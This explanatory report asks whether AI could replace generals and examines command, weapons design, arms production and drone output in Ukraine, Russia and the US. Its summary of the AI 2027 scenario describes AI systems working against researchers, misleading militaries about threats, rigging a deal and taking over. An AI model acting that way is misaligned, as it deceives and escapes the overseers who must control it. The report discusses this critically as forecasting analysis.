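# Could AI Replace Generals? Automated Weapons Design, Arms Production and Battle Planning

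## What is the claim, and what does a general do?

Armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, suggest targets and steer drones. Some AI developers, forecasters and military scholars argue that very capable AI could also design weapons, run the factories that make them, plan battles and direct the forces that fight them. They expect rivalry between states to push governments to allow this. If they are right, machines would take over much of the work now done by generals and their headquarters, weapons engineers and factory managers.

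### Three versions of the claim

The most concrete version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) pictures powerful AI as a virtual country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre. Ten million each could work on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. Amodei wrote that a nation with such AI, facing one without it or even one three years behind, could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

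The numbers are illustrative, and Amodei doesn't try to derive them. The passage is also conditional, although he thinks another year or two of current trends would probably be enough to meet the condition. He doesn't say who would give the orders, and ten million strategists sound more like an enormous planning office than a general. Elsewhere in the essay, he accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) against foreign enemies. But he wants those weapons, and any AI that coordinates them, to be subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers.

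Amodei has competing interests here. His company sells the kind of system he describes, and the tighter controls on chip exports to China that he recommends would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Yet Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, arguing that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic puts the cost at billions of dollars in lost business, shortly before an expected stock market listing. By September, the department's technology chief had confirmed that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had left Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*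 (Constantin, 2026). This makes it hard to read the essay as a simple sales pitch to the military, though Anthropic may also profit from a reputation for caution.

James Lacey goes further. He teaches at the Marine Corps War College, and his *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), which Small Wars Journal published in August, opens with three propositions about American wars after 2030:

1. AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the early engagements that matter most.
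2. Any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose.
3. If both of those are true, officers must understand war at every level as deeply as humanly possible.

A human is *in* the loop if a person must approve each action, *on* the loop if a person can watch and intervene, and *out* of the loop if no one is involved once the system is running.

Lacey makes his propositions depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as humans do. He later writes that even if AGI is decades away, an AI good enough for war is inevitable and may arrive before Christmas, because the US military has so many recorded exercises, tests and simulations to train it on. This second argument is much weaker, because records of exercises show what American forces did against people playing the enemy, which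 is an unreliable guide to what a real enemy will do.

Lacey also leaves more to humans than his propositions suggest. He says humans must make the decision to start a war, because false alarms have already brought the world close to nuclear war, although he wants systems that can defend themselves without permission if the enemy strikes first. After the opening battle, the loser may refuse to give in, or both sides may run out of drones and missiles. He expects that soldiers supported by AI would then have to take and hold ground. He concedes that AGI might prove brittle when it meets something outside its training data. He has a clear interest in the argument, since he educates officers for a living and his third proposition makes that education more important than ever.

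*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest version of the claim, in a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research until, in December 2027, it has superintelligence, meaning an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Before then, the President wonders whether it is safe to connect such systems to military command networks. Researchers find signs that the company's AI is working against them, but a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using it because the Chinese are only two months behind.

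In 2028 the next model, Agent-5, convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and promises better ones within months. Senior officers put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. China's AI makes the same case in Beijing, and in both countries AI becomes the central planner of new zones of factories and laboratories. The two governments then agree to end the arms build-up and replace both AI systems with a single shared successor. But the AI systems have rigged the deal, and in 2030 the successor kills nearly everyone. The same team wrote another ending from the same starting point, in which the company slows down and humans stay in control.

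In the darker ending, the two countries never fight. The generals hand over control because they trust a machine's account of a threat that they cannot check for themselves.

Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Larsen previously founded an AI safety advocacy group. The team describe *AI 2027* as a prediction, not a recommendation, but a frightening scenario helps their July 2026 call to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The team also have a smaller link in the other direction, because one member came from a venture firm with an early investment in Anthropic. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, mentioned this in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

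The group checks its own work. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it estimated that AI progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and admitted that China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario had predicted. That is a respectable record for a forecast of this kind, but it covers areas such as coding and computing power, so it is weak evidence about what generals will do in 2028.

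These three sources are also not independent, so their agreement should count for less than it seems to. Lacey cites Amodei's expectations about when AGI will arrive and calls the timelines in *AI 2027* "remarkably accurate". *AI 2027* borrows Amodei's phrase about a country of geniuses.

### Five claims that can come apart

Underneath the three versions are five separate claims, and the three sources do not all make all of them.

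| Claim | Amodei | Lacey | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can design weapons | Yes: ten million "geniuses" on weapons research | Says little, though his AI systems reprogram themselves during the war | Yes: new weapons within months |
| AI can run weapons production | Yes: ten million on drone manufacture | Does not need it: US industry on a war footing could build enough drones | Yes: AI as central planner |
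| AI can plan battles | Yes: ten million on strategy | Yes, with officers before the war and alone during it | Yes: AI becomes the trusted adviser of military leaders |
| AI can direct forces | Takes it as possible and wants human overseers | Yes, entirely, in the opening battles | Yes, from 2028 |
| Rivalry will make states let it | In part: democracies must lead and may need autonomous weapons | Yes: whoever keeps humans in the loop loses | Yes: each side's AI points to the other's weapons |

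An AI could design a superb missile that no factory can make in quantity. It could write better plans than any headquarters but be legally barred from giving orders. Rivalry could also push a state to put AI in charge of its forces before AI is competent to command them, which seems the worst case. AI would then have replaced generals, as predicted, but the country would lose the war.

The first four claims are about ability, and each may be false of today's AI but true of a much more capable one. The last claim is about what states would choose, which depends on fear, law and domestic politics at least as much as on technology. Lacey's article moves between these questions rather freely. He starts with a targeting system that the US military uses today, and within a few pages he is describing thousands of swarms of thousands of drones each. Success with the targeting system is some evidence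 that the swarms would succeed too, but not much.

### What generals and their staffs do

A commander is the officer with legal authority to give orders to a force and responsibility for what it does. Generals, and admirals at sea, command the large forces, from a division of ten thousand or more soldiers up to all of a country's forces in a region. Many generals, though, command no fighting force and instead run training, procurement or another officer's headquarters. Command and control is the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces.

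Military thinkers divide war into three levels. The tactical level is the single fight, such as an attack on a ridge. At the operational level, commanders combine fights into a campaign, mainly by deciding where to fight, in what order, and with what share of the available troops, fuel and ammunition. At the strategic level, political leaders are supposed to decide, with advice from generals, what the war is for and what the state will spend on it. Generals work mostly at the operational level, while keeping the strategic level in mind.

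Lacey's AI force has the same three levels of command. Suppose a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 on the first. A tactical command agent reassigns some of the remaining 9,000. If the enemy destroys the whole swarm, a higher agent sends drones from elsewhere. If losses in the Taiwan Strait become very heavy, an operational agent may move forces in from other regions, or abandon the Strait and look for better opportunities.

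Reassigning drones is more or less arithmetic, but much of what people expect from a commander is harder to specify in software. *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group that favours military AI, describes command as how humans cope with fog, friction, fear, uncertainty and change. Fog is the general's ignorance of what is going on, and friction is everything that goes wrong between a plan and its execution. The paper says command draws on imagination, courage, genius, empathy and morality.

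Armies partly remedy fog and friction through what the US Army calls mission command, in which the commander tells subordinates the purpose and leaves much of the method to them. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, the Army's ingredients for this include competence, mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. The key document is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result wanted, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. It can be short because its readers have had similar training and can guess what the commander would want. Lacey's version would run to tens of thousands of pages, because he assumes that AI will pursue the intent without moral or humane considerations unless somebody has written those in. A document of that length is closer to a legal code than to an intent, and writing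 it would be a large job.

A commander's staff are the officers who gather information, draft plans and write orders. For a given task they usually prepare several courses of action, which are candidate plans stating which forces do what, where and when. The commander picks one or sends the staff back to try again. Benjamin Jensen, a scholar of military strategy and a US Army reserve officer, argued in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* that Napoleon would still recognise the arrangement. It has mostly just grown, as every new domain, such as air, space or information, added people to headquarters. The extra people made coordination harder and command posts bigger, and therefore easier for missiles and drones to find.

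Large language models matter here because much staff work is reading and writing. These are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that produce text, code and plans on request. A model given software tools, a memory and a way to plan its next step becomes an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps with little or no instruction in between. Another article in War on the Rocks points out that an agent, unlike a junior officer, does not become answerable for carrying out the orders it takes, so the human commander has to own every authority and every risk.

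### Four degrees of delegation

So a state could hand over several things, and more or less of each. Suppose an army receives its fuel and ammunition through a port, and the enemy attacks the port with missiles, drones and explosive boats. The general in charge of defending it has two air-defence batteries, some patrol boats and too few interceptors to stop everything.

At the lowest degree, AI advises generals but replaces them no more than a good map does. An officer asks a model what the last ten raids had in common and learns that most came before dawn and targeted the fuel pier. The staff consider this and write their plan much as they always did, though a few analysts have less work.

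At the next degree of automation, AI drafts plans and a human chooses among them. Overnight, a group of agents produces three courses of action: mass both batteries around the fuel pier, split them to cover the ammunition stores as well, or send the loaded ships out to sea and accept more damage ashore. The general picks one and the agents write the orders. The targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target through approval and attack to assessing the result, can work the same way, with software doing the finding and matching and an officer approving each strike. The general still decides, but only among the options the agents have kept, and a tired officer at four in the morning may simply take the top one. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

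Next, AI decides within human limits. Before the raid, the general orders that the fuel pier be defended first, that nothing fire into the ferry lane, and that a third of the interceptors stay in reserve. When the drones come, the system moves the batteries, chooses the targets and fires. An officer may be on the loop, watching and able to stop it, or there may be no one supervising. The general's job ends when the shooting starts, which is where Lacey puts his "last order". A responsibility gap can also open here, because if the system sinks a ferry despite the general's orders, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible.

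At the highest degree, AI also sets the aims. It might decide that the port is not worth the interceptors and give it up. Or it might strike launch sites deep inside the enemy's country to end the raids, which would widen the war. A general today would need political approval for that, so an AI with this much authority would replace both the general and the cabinet.

The degrees are not sharply separated. Lacey's operational agents, which may abandon the Taiwan Strait, are supposedly acting within the commander's intent, yet most governments would regard giving up the Strait as a decision about what the war is for. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions in 2028, and officials almost always grant it. Formally, the AI drafts and humans choose, but in practice the humans have stopped choosing, and this required no change in law or orders.

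AI would change the staff's work long before then. An army can let AI move from advising to drafting without changing anyone's legal authority, and drafting is the staff's main job. Jensen writes that experiments, including his own at Marine Corps University, point to the end of traditional staff roles. His team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also compared designs for an AI-assisted staff in three scenarios: a blockade, missile strikes and an invasion across a strait, as China might attempt against Taiwan. The best-performing design kept humans in the loop and had agents revise the plan continuously, so that the commander always had options to refine. He gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Even Jensen, who is enthusiastic about AI agents, wants a smaller staff but keeps the commander. Officers learn how a large force works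 in staff jobs before they command one, so an army that cuts those jobs will need another way to produce generals who can recognize a bad AI plan.

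## Can AI design weapons faster than people can?

Amodei would put ten million of his AI "geniuses" to work on weapons research, and in *AI 2027* a superintelligent adviser promises the American military better weapons within months. The Pentagon currently takes over 12 years on average to deliver a new capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO expects the average to rise because several programmes have postponed intermediate milestones without moving their delivery dates.

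The average covers the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, including nuclear submarines and satellites, so it is a poor guide to small drones. How much AI can shorten those 12 years depends on how much of the time is spent on work that AI can do.

### From requirement to approval

In the earlier port example, a general has too few interceptors to stop every incoming missile and drone. The army could start a programme to develop a cheap interceptor drone.

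Someone must first write the requirement, which states what the drone has to do and at what price. A language model could read the reports of every raid and produce a draft in an afternoon. Scientists already use AI mainly for this kind of work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found from half a million messages that reading and writing make up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. A far more capable system might also predict how the enemy will change its raids, and specify the drone that the port will need in three years.

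Requirements have bigger problems than slow drafting. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, found that the Pentagon had spent billions of dollars on equipment that did not consistently meet troops' needs or arrive on time, partly because it had difficulty getting users' feedback and sharing data. AI could collect the feedback, but officers who want different drones would still have to resolve their disagreement.

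Next, engineers choose a concept, such as a fast single-use drone or a slower reusable one. Models can propose dozens of concepts at almost no cost. A superintelligence might have its greatest advantage at this stage, because it could find a concept that no engineer has considered.

Engineers then simulate the concepts to check whether each drone would fly, hold together and reach its target. AI models can learn to approximate slow simulations, which lets engineers run many more of them. But each run still takes time, energy and computing power. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once reasoning is abundant, the hard part is deciding which idea to simulate next. A more capable AI would presumably waste fewer runs.

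During detailed design, engineers specify every part, material and line of software. AI probably saves the most labour at this stage today, because so much of the work is code and calculation. A far more capable system might finish the drawings overnight and also make the drone easier to manufacture, though mass-producing it is a separate problem.

Then someone has to build a prototype. AI can order the parts and program the machine tools, but the motors may still take weeks to arrive. Better robots would help, and so would a design that uses parts already in stock.

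After that, the army flies the drone in rain, against jamming and with tired soldiers handling it roughly. AI can plan these tests and sift the results within minutes, but an eight-hour endurance flight still takes eight hours. Finally, officials certify that the drone is safe to store and fly, and lawyers review whether the army may legally use it. AI can assemble the evidence for them, but a cautious official may still refuse to certify the drone.

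Developers want real flights even when they are testing an AI. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced in July that a modified Air Force F-16 was flying with an AI agent in control and a human on the loop. An earlier test aircraft, the X-62A, had already shown that an AI agent could fly a fighter in a dogfight. The Air Force and DARPA still converted a group of ordinary F-16s to test AI pilots in the air. These AI agents fly aircraft rather than design them, but they are software, which developers can copy and simulate as often as they like. An interceptor drone with a new engine would need flight tests even more.

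### What AI has designed so far

The clearest case of AI-led weapons engineering is a small US Army drone, but the source is weak. ZUERST!'s *Technik-Sensation* (2026), an article in a partisan German magazine, says that the Army used AI to develop the drone within 24 hours. Staff gave the AI written prompts and used unspecified "adaptation software", and the design reportedly took ten minutes. The Army then printed the parts on commercial 3D printers in a mobile container, and three people assembled them. At an event at Edwards Air Force Base, the drone, which weighs less than nine kilograms, flew for 8 hours and 41 minutes and set an endurance record.

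If the account is right, this is a real engineering result, because a bad design would not have stayed up for eight hours. But the drone is a simple craft that resembles a model aeroplane, which people have been designing for a long time. The article doesn't explain how much the people writing the prompts knew about aircraft, or how many designs they threw away. A calm endurance flight also reveals little about how the drone would cope with jamming.

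If the design took ten minutes out of 24 hours, an AI a hundred times faster would have saved the Army less than ten minutes.

A second, better-documented speed-up is in software. Terrill (2026) reports in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* that Honeywell Aerospace used Hivemind to achieve autonomous flight, an important capability for drones, in six weeks instead of 54. The figures come from Shield AI, which sells Hivemind and has an incentive to choose a slow comparison. Engineers also use Hivemind to develop autonomous flight, so the case provides little evidence about whether AI could design the aircraft.

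Neither example comes close to a new fighter engine or a long-range missile. Armed forces don't publish their best work, so the thin public record is only weak evidence that nobody has gone further. Still, anyone who expects AI to design major weapons within months is extrapolating a long way from a printed drone and some flight software.

### Why a hundredfold speed-up may save only four years

Suppose that AI accelerates a share *f* of the work in a programme, and makes that share *s* times faster. The rest takes as long as before. Then:

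new time = old time × [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much time a program saves when only part of it runs faster. If AI makes 40% of the work in a ten-year weapons programme a hundred times faster, the new time is 10 × (0.6 + 0.004), or about six years. The accelerated part shrinks from four years to about two weeks, but even an infinitely fast AI could not shorten the other six years.

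The numbers are illustrative. Once *s* is large, *f* matters much more than *s*. The table shows how long the same ten-year programme would take under other assumptions.

| Share of work accelerated | AI 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.0 years | 6.4 years | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 80% | 6.0 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 2.0 years |
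| 95% | 5.3 years | 1.5 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

Doubling the speed of 80% of the work saves about as much time as making 40% of it a hundred times faster. *AI 2027* more or less requires development time to fall from ten years to six months. An AI that makes tasks a hundred times faster would have to speed up about 96% of the work to achieve that, leaving only about 4% for tasks it doesn't speed up, such as building, flight testing and negotiating budgets.

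Civilian research gives some idea of what *f* might be. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions and also models how far AI could raise scientific output. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with current AI and rise at most 15- or 16-fold if AI automated every step that isn't physical. The study presents these as scenarios, not forecasts. A sixteenfold gain implies an *f* of about 94% under the formula, which is simpler than the study's model. However, people in these two fields mostly work at computers. Researchers hardly used Claude for the tasks that the study rated least suited to AI, which include most physical work, and a missile programme involves a lot of physical work.

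The formula can also be too pessimistic. It treats the remaining work as fixed, but a better design fails fewer tests, so good engineering by AI would also shorten testing. A far more capable AI might notice in week two that a wing will crack, a flaw human engineers would have found in year five.

Cheap design also makes it easier to redesign a weapon repeatedly. GAO contrasts the Pentagon's usual linear development, in which officials fix the requirements at the start, with the iterative cycles of leading companies, which deliver a basic but usable version and then improve it. An army that fielded a mediocre interceptor after one year and redesigned it every month might never need a version that takes ten years to develop. AI is well suited to this approach, which works much better for small drones than for submarines.

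Some of the remaining years are taken up by budgets, approvals and disputes between offices, and a frightened government could remove many of these delays without any AI. Others are taken up by technology that doesn't work yet. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the Pentagon's rapid development route with immature technologies, and seven of the eight programmes that GAO examined on that route still have immature technologies. Faster design work doesn't help much if the seeker in a missile's nose can't yet detect the target, though AI that sped up the underlying science would help.

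### Can simulation replace the test range?

If engineers could test a weapon in software, *f* would rise and the calculation would favor AI much more. The evidence from science so far is that when thinking gets faster, the delay moves to the physical work.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to physical experiments and checking over the past two years, Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% had a shrinking one.

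Checking AI's output also takes up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Most still save much of the time. He added that fields differ a lot, because a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist has to make a predicted protein and try it in a living system. Weapons are more like proteins, because a design usually has to be built and tested.

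The survey is limited evidence about weapons. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and weapons engineers work under rules and secrecy that most scientists don't. Fewer than half of the scientists reported that their bottleneck had moved downstream. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders, but DeepMind also took part in the survey, so this is not independent confirmation. It is reasonable to guess that the test range will be the limit for the next few years, but not to conclude that it always will be.

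Weapons programmes have barely begun to replace physical tests with digital ones. The most ambitious digital tool is a digital twin, a model of the whole system that updates with live data from the real system. GAO found that only four of 48 programmes had developed or planned a full digital twin, and only four were testing, or planned to test, a complete digital prototype in a simulated operational environment. At least 30 of 41 programmes had tested or planned to test a physical prototype in realistic conditions.

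These numbers describe only what the Pentagon does now, and a supporter of AI could fairly take them as a sign of how much time could be saved. The Navy, for example, wants to use digital twins to rely less on physical prototypes for its next attack submarine. AI could ease some of the obstacles that programme offices reported to GAO, such as the labour of building a model and connecting it to old systems. Others are legal or bureaucratic. Contractors own some of the data, and secret programmes keep their computers disconnected from other networks.

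More fundamentally, engineers can trust a simulation only where they know it matches reality, and they usually learn this from physical tests. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI might even slow science down, by making such good predictions from a wrong theory that researchers keep the theory for longer. Engineers could similarly be misled by a simulated missile that performs very well under slightly wrong physics. A simulation of the port also can't include a jammer that the enemy has not yet revealed.

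Better simulation would probably raise *f* a lot for the tenth version of a familiar drone, because engineers can check the model against nine earlier versions. It would help less with a completely new kind of weapon. A superintelligence could still choose each test more cleverly and learn more from it, so an army might need 20 flights instead of 200, but it would still have to carry them out.

A government can also save time by testing less, but soldiers then discover the faults in combat. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that a watchdog found that, after staff cuts, weapons were reaching American troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. AI would increase the temptation to skip testing, because a state could have a hundred promising designs and only one crowded test range.

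### Would one superweapon decide everything?

The most dramatic argument for AI weapons design is that a single breakthrough might give one state a decisive lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI-made "superweapons" that could do this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a data company that sells to the Pentagon, at the time.

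They distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its enemies in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Their examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", a state could escape nuclear retaliation as well, and its rivals would be at its mercy. It might find every missile submarine, locate every mobile launcher, or build missile defences that stop whatever the enemy fires back.

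Their argument doesn't depend on any one of these weapons. They call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", and expect some superweapons to be ones nobody has yet imagined. They write that a state that alone had superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

That comparison, like Amodei's Marines facing medieval swordsmen, assumes that the winners already have the weapons. Thousands of local allies and, before long, a smallpox epidemic also helped Cortés. A superintelligence that designed a brilliant missile shield would still need somebody to build and test it, and the formula applies to that work as much as to building and testing a drone.

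But it applies very unevenly across their list. A cyberweapon is software, so AI could write it, test it on copies of the target's systems and use it without a factory. Its *f* might be close to one, which makes it the most plausible of their superweapons on a short timescale. A search for mobile launchers might need only better analysis of satellite images that a state already collects. A transparent ocean probably needs new sensors in the water. A missile shield needs many interceptors, as well as tests that rivals can watch.

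The delay matters because a monopoly depends on rivals not catching up or interfering. If a superweapon takes six years to arrive instead of six months, rivals have far longer to spy on it, copy it or sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect a threatened state to consider sabotaging the leader's AI project, or attacking its data centres, before the lead becomes decisive. But Pruet and colleagues point out that advances inside a small data centre may be almost impossible to see from outside. A rival might learn of the weapon only when physical tests began.

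Pruet and colleagues, in a paper for OpenAI, doubt that individual weapons should be the main worry. Citing the historian Paul Kennedy, they argue that general-purpose technology and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Inventors made the marine chronometer, for instance, so that merchant ships could work out their longitude, but it also helped European navies reach countries that had once been safe from them. Steamships and quinine similarly extended the reach of European armies. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told them that a country that quietly used AI to develop fusion power or a $500 electric car could own the world economy.

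This claim is convenient for OpenAI, which sells general-purpose AI and would rather not sell superweapons. I think it is still the better guide to most of history, but it holds only "often", and the atomic bomb, which Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind throughout, is a major exception. The American bomb also came out of the world's biggest economy, so it is evidence for both sides.

The two papers are closer than they seem, because Pruet and colleagues also take very fast military science seriously. They imagine AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, which would give navies a century's worth of advances by 2040. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the time that submarine retired.

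By the formula, a tenfold gain requires AI to accelerate at least 90% of the work, but researchers in this field have to build instruments and take them to sea. Better superconductors would help, and AI shows promise in the search for them, but Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough. Even with a perfect sensor design, a navy would have to make the sensors in large numbers and spread them across an ocean before it found many submarines. A country with strong industry could do both much sooner than one with only a clever AI.

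## Can AI run weapons factories?

Suppose the army in the port example now has a good interceptor drone and wants 10,000 a month. The number of drones the port gets depends on how much of a factory's work AI can do and whether the parts are available.

### What it takes to make 10,000 drones a month

First, someone has to order the materials. A factory that makes 10,000 four-motor drones a month needs 40,000 motors a month, as well as batteries, chips and explosives. Manufacturers have used software to calculate orders like these for decades. An AI agent could also follow up with suppliers, compare quotes and notice that a battery maker is about to miss a delivery, but it can't buy more motors than suppliers can make.

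A manager then decides which machine does which job, and when. Software is already good at this because it is mostly a mathematical problem. AI would help most when the plan breaks down, for example when a moulding machine fails and the night shift has to reschedule the work.

Better AI could help most with programming the robots. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, as Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. But the arms couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, which was expensive. That is worth doing for a car door that stays the same for years, but usually not for a drone whose design changes every month. Robots that could look at a part and work out how to pick it up would make short production runs worth automating. Binder's examples of what such robots can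 do today are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, so they would need to improve before they could assemble weapons.

Running a weapons factory also involves inspecting the drones and repairing the machines. Cameras and image-recognition software already find cracks and missing screws in many plants. Repair is harder to automate, because a mechanic may have to squeeze behind a machine and free a rusted bolt. AI can often predict faults from a machine's vibrations, and it could guide a novice through the repair, but a person or a very capable robot still has to do the physical work.

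Finally, the factory has to handle design changes. If the enemy starts jamming the drone's radio, the factory has to order a different radio, reprogram its robots and change its tests. An AI that ran all of these steps could make the switch in days if the new radios were in stock.

Existing arms plants mostly automate single tasks. The U.S. Army's *Army accelerates sweeping transformation across the organic industrial base* lists new welding robots on the Abrams tank line and a modernised bomb line among the Army's 2025 investments. Military Times (2025) reported that the Army also planned to install a printer that could make up to 60 small drones an hour for less than $100 each. Running nonstop at that rate, it would make about 43,000 a month, over four times what the port needs. But under the Army's plan, one depot prints frames and propellers, a second makes motors, wiring and electronics,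 and a third makes batteries and assembles the drones. A very fast printer would mostly leave the third depot storing frames until the motors arrive.

Even a factory that makes robots needs many workers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, describes RoboFab, where the American company Agility builds humanoid robots. RoboFab currently makes between 150 and 500 robots a year and aims to make 10,000 with a staff of 500, or 20 per employee. Denain and Rivière expect much larger plants to need fewer workers per robot, and estimate that such plants could make ten million humanoids a year with 40,000 to 120,000 workers. A large country could find that many workers without help from AI, so replacing them would cut costs but might not raise output much.

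### Drone production in Ukraine, Russia and the United States

The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly a country can mass-produce a new weapon. Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The Defence Ministry plans to make more than 7 million in 2026, Wall (2026) reports in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*.

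Most of these are probably first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually to crash a small explosive charge into a target. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. Actual output may be lower, and officials have a reason to quote large numbers because Ukraine wants foreign governments to pay for more production. TechRadar (2026) reports that independent analysts expect output of only 5 or 6 million drones of all kinds in 2026.

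Russia is at about the same level. Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrsky, said Moscow plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, along with 7.8 million warheads for various types of drone (Kyiv Post, *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns*, 2026). Ukraine's General Staff put the increase over 2025 at 3 million (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026). These figures come from Russia's enemy and describe a plan, so they call for some caution.

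AI doesn't explain this growth. Ukraine's FPV industry began in small workshops and now has over 160 companies, according to the Security Council's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026). Both countries build their drones largely from cheap Chinese components already in mass production.

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand drones and other uncrewed systems within two years. Troops had received only hundreds by the deadline, according to officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025), although a former director of the programme said that thousands more were on contract. DroneXL (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, blamed technical failures and buying mistakes. Several of the chosen systems repeatedly failed in testing, so a faster factory would have produced more systems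 that didn't work.

The Pentagon then announced Drone Dominance, a plan to buy 340,000 small attack drones by January 2028, with the first 30,000 due by July 2026, MeriTalk reported. Companies compete for orders in four rounds, called gauntlets. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a plan for orders to grow from 30,000 to 150,000 drones per round and for the price per drone to fall from $5,000 to $2,300.

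By 25 August 2026, the winners of the Drone Dominance programme's first round had delivered 13,440 drones, according to the programme's tracker, cited in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). The tracker listed orders for 22,320, although officials say they ordered 30,000. The contracts had allowed four and a half months, but after more than five, only three of the eleven companies had delivered everything. Roblin attributes the delays to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips, sensors and other parts. American law bars the military from using the Chinese components that Ukraine and Russia rely on, and Western suppliers don't yet make enough of their own.

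The officials who designed the programme knew about the shortage and intended the orders partly to push suppliers to expand. The drones themselves improved quickly. In the first round, only 24% of drones flew 10 kilometres. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that in the second round, a few months later, all eleven models that the Pentagon tested at long range reached 15 kilometres. Engineers had improved the next drone while companies were still looking for parts for the last one, which suggests that faster design was not what the Pentagon needed most in this case.

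The programme's target also seems to have shrunk. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) gives a goal of more than 200,000 drones by 2027, at a target price of about $3,000 each rather than $2,300. This goal may be compatible with the original one, which had a deadline of the start of 2028. After the second round, orders and planned orders came to about 90,000 drones.

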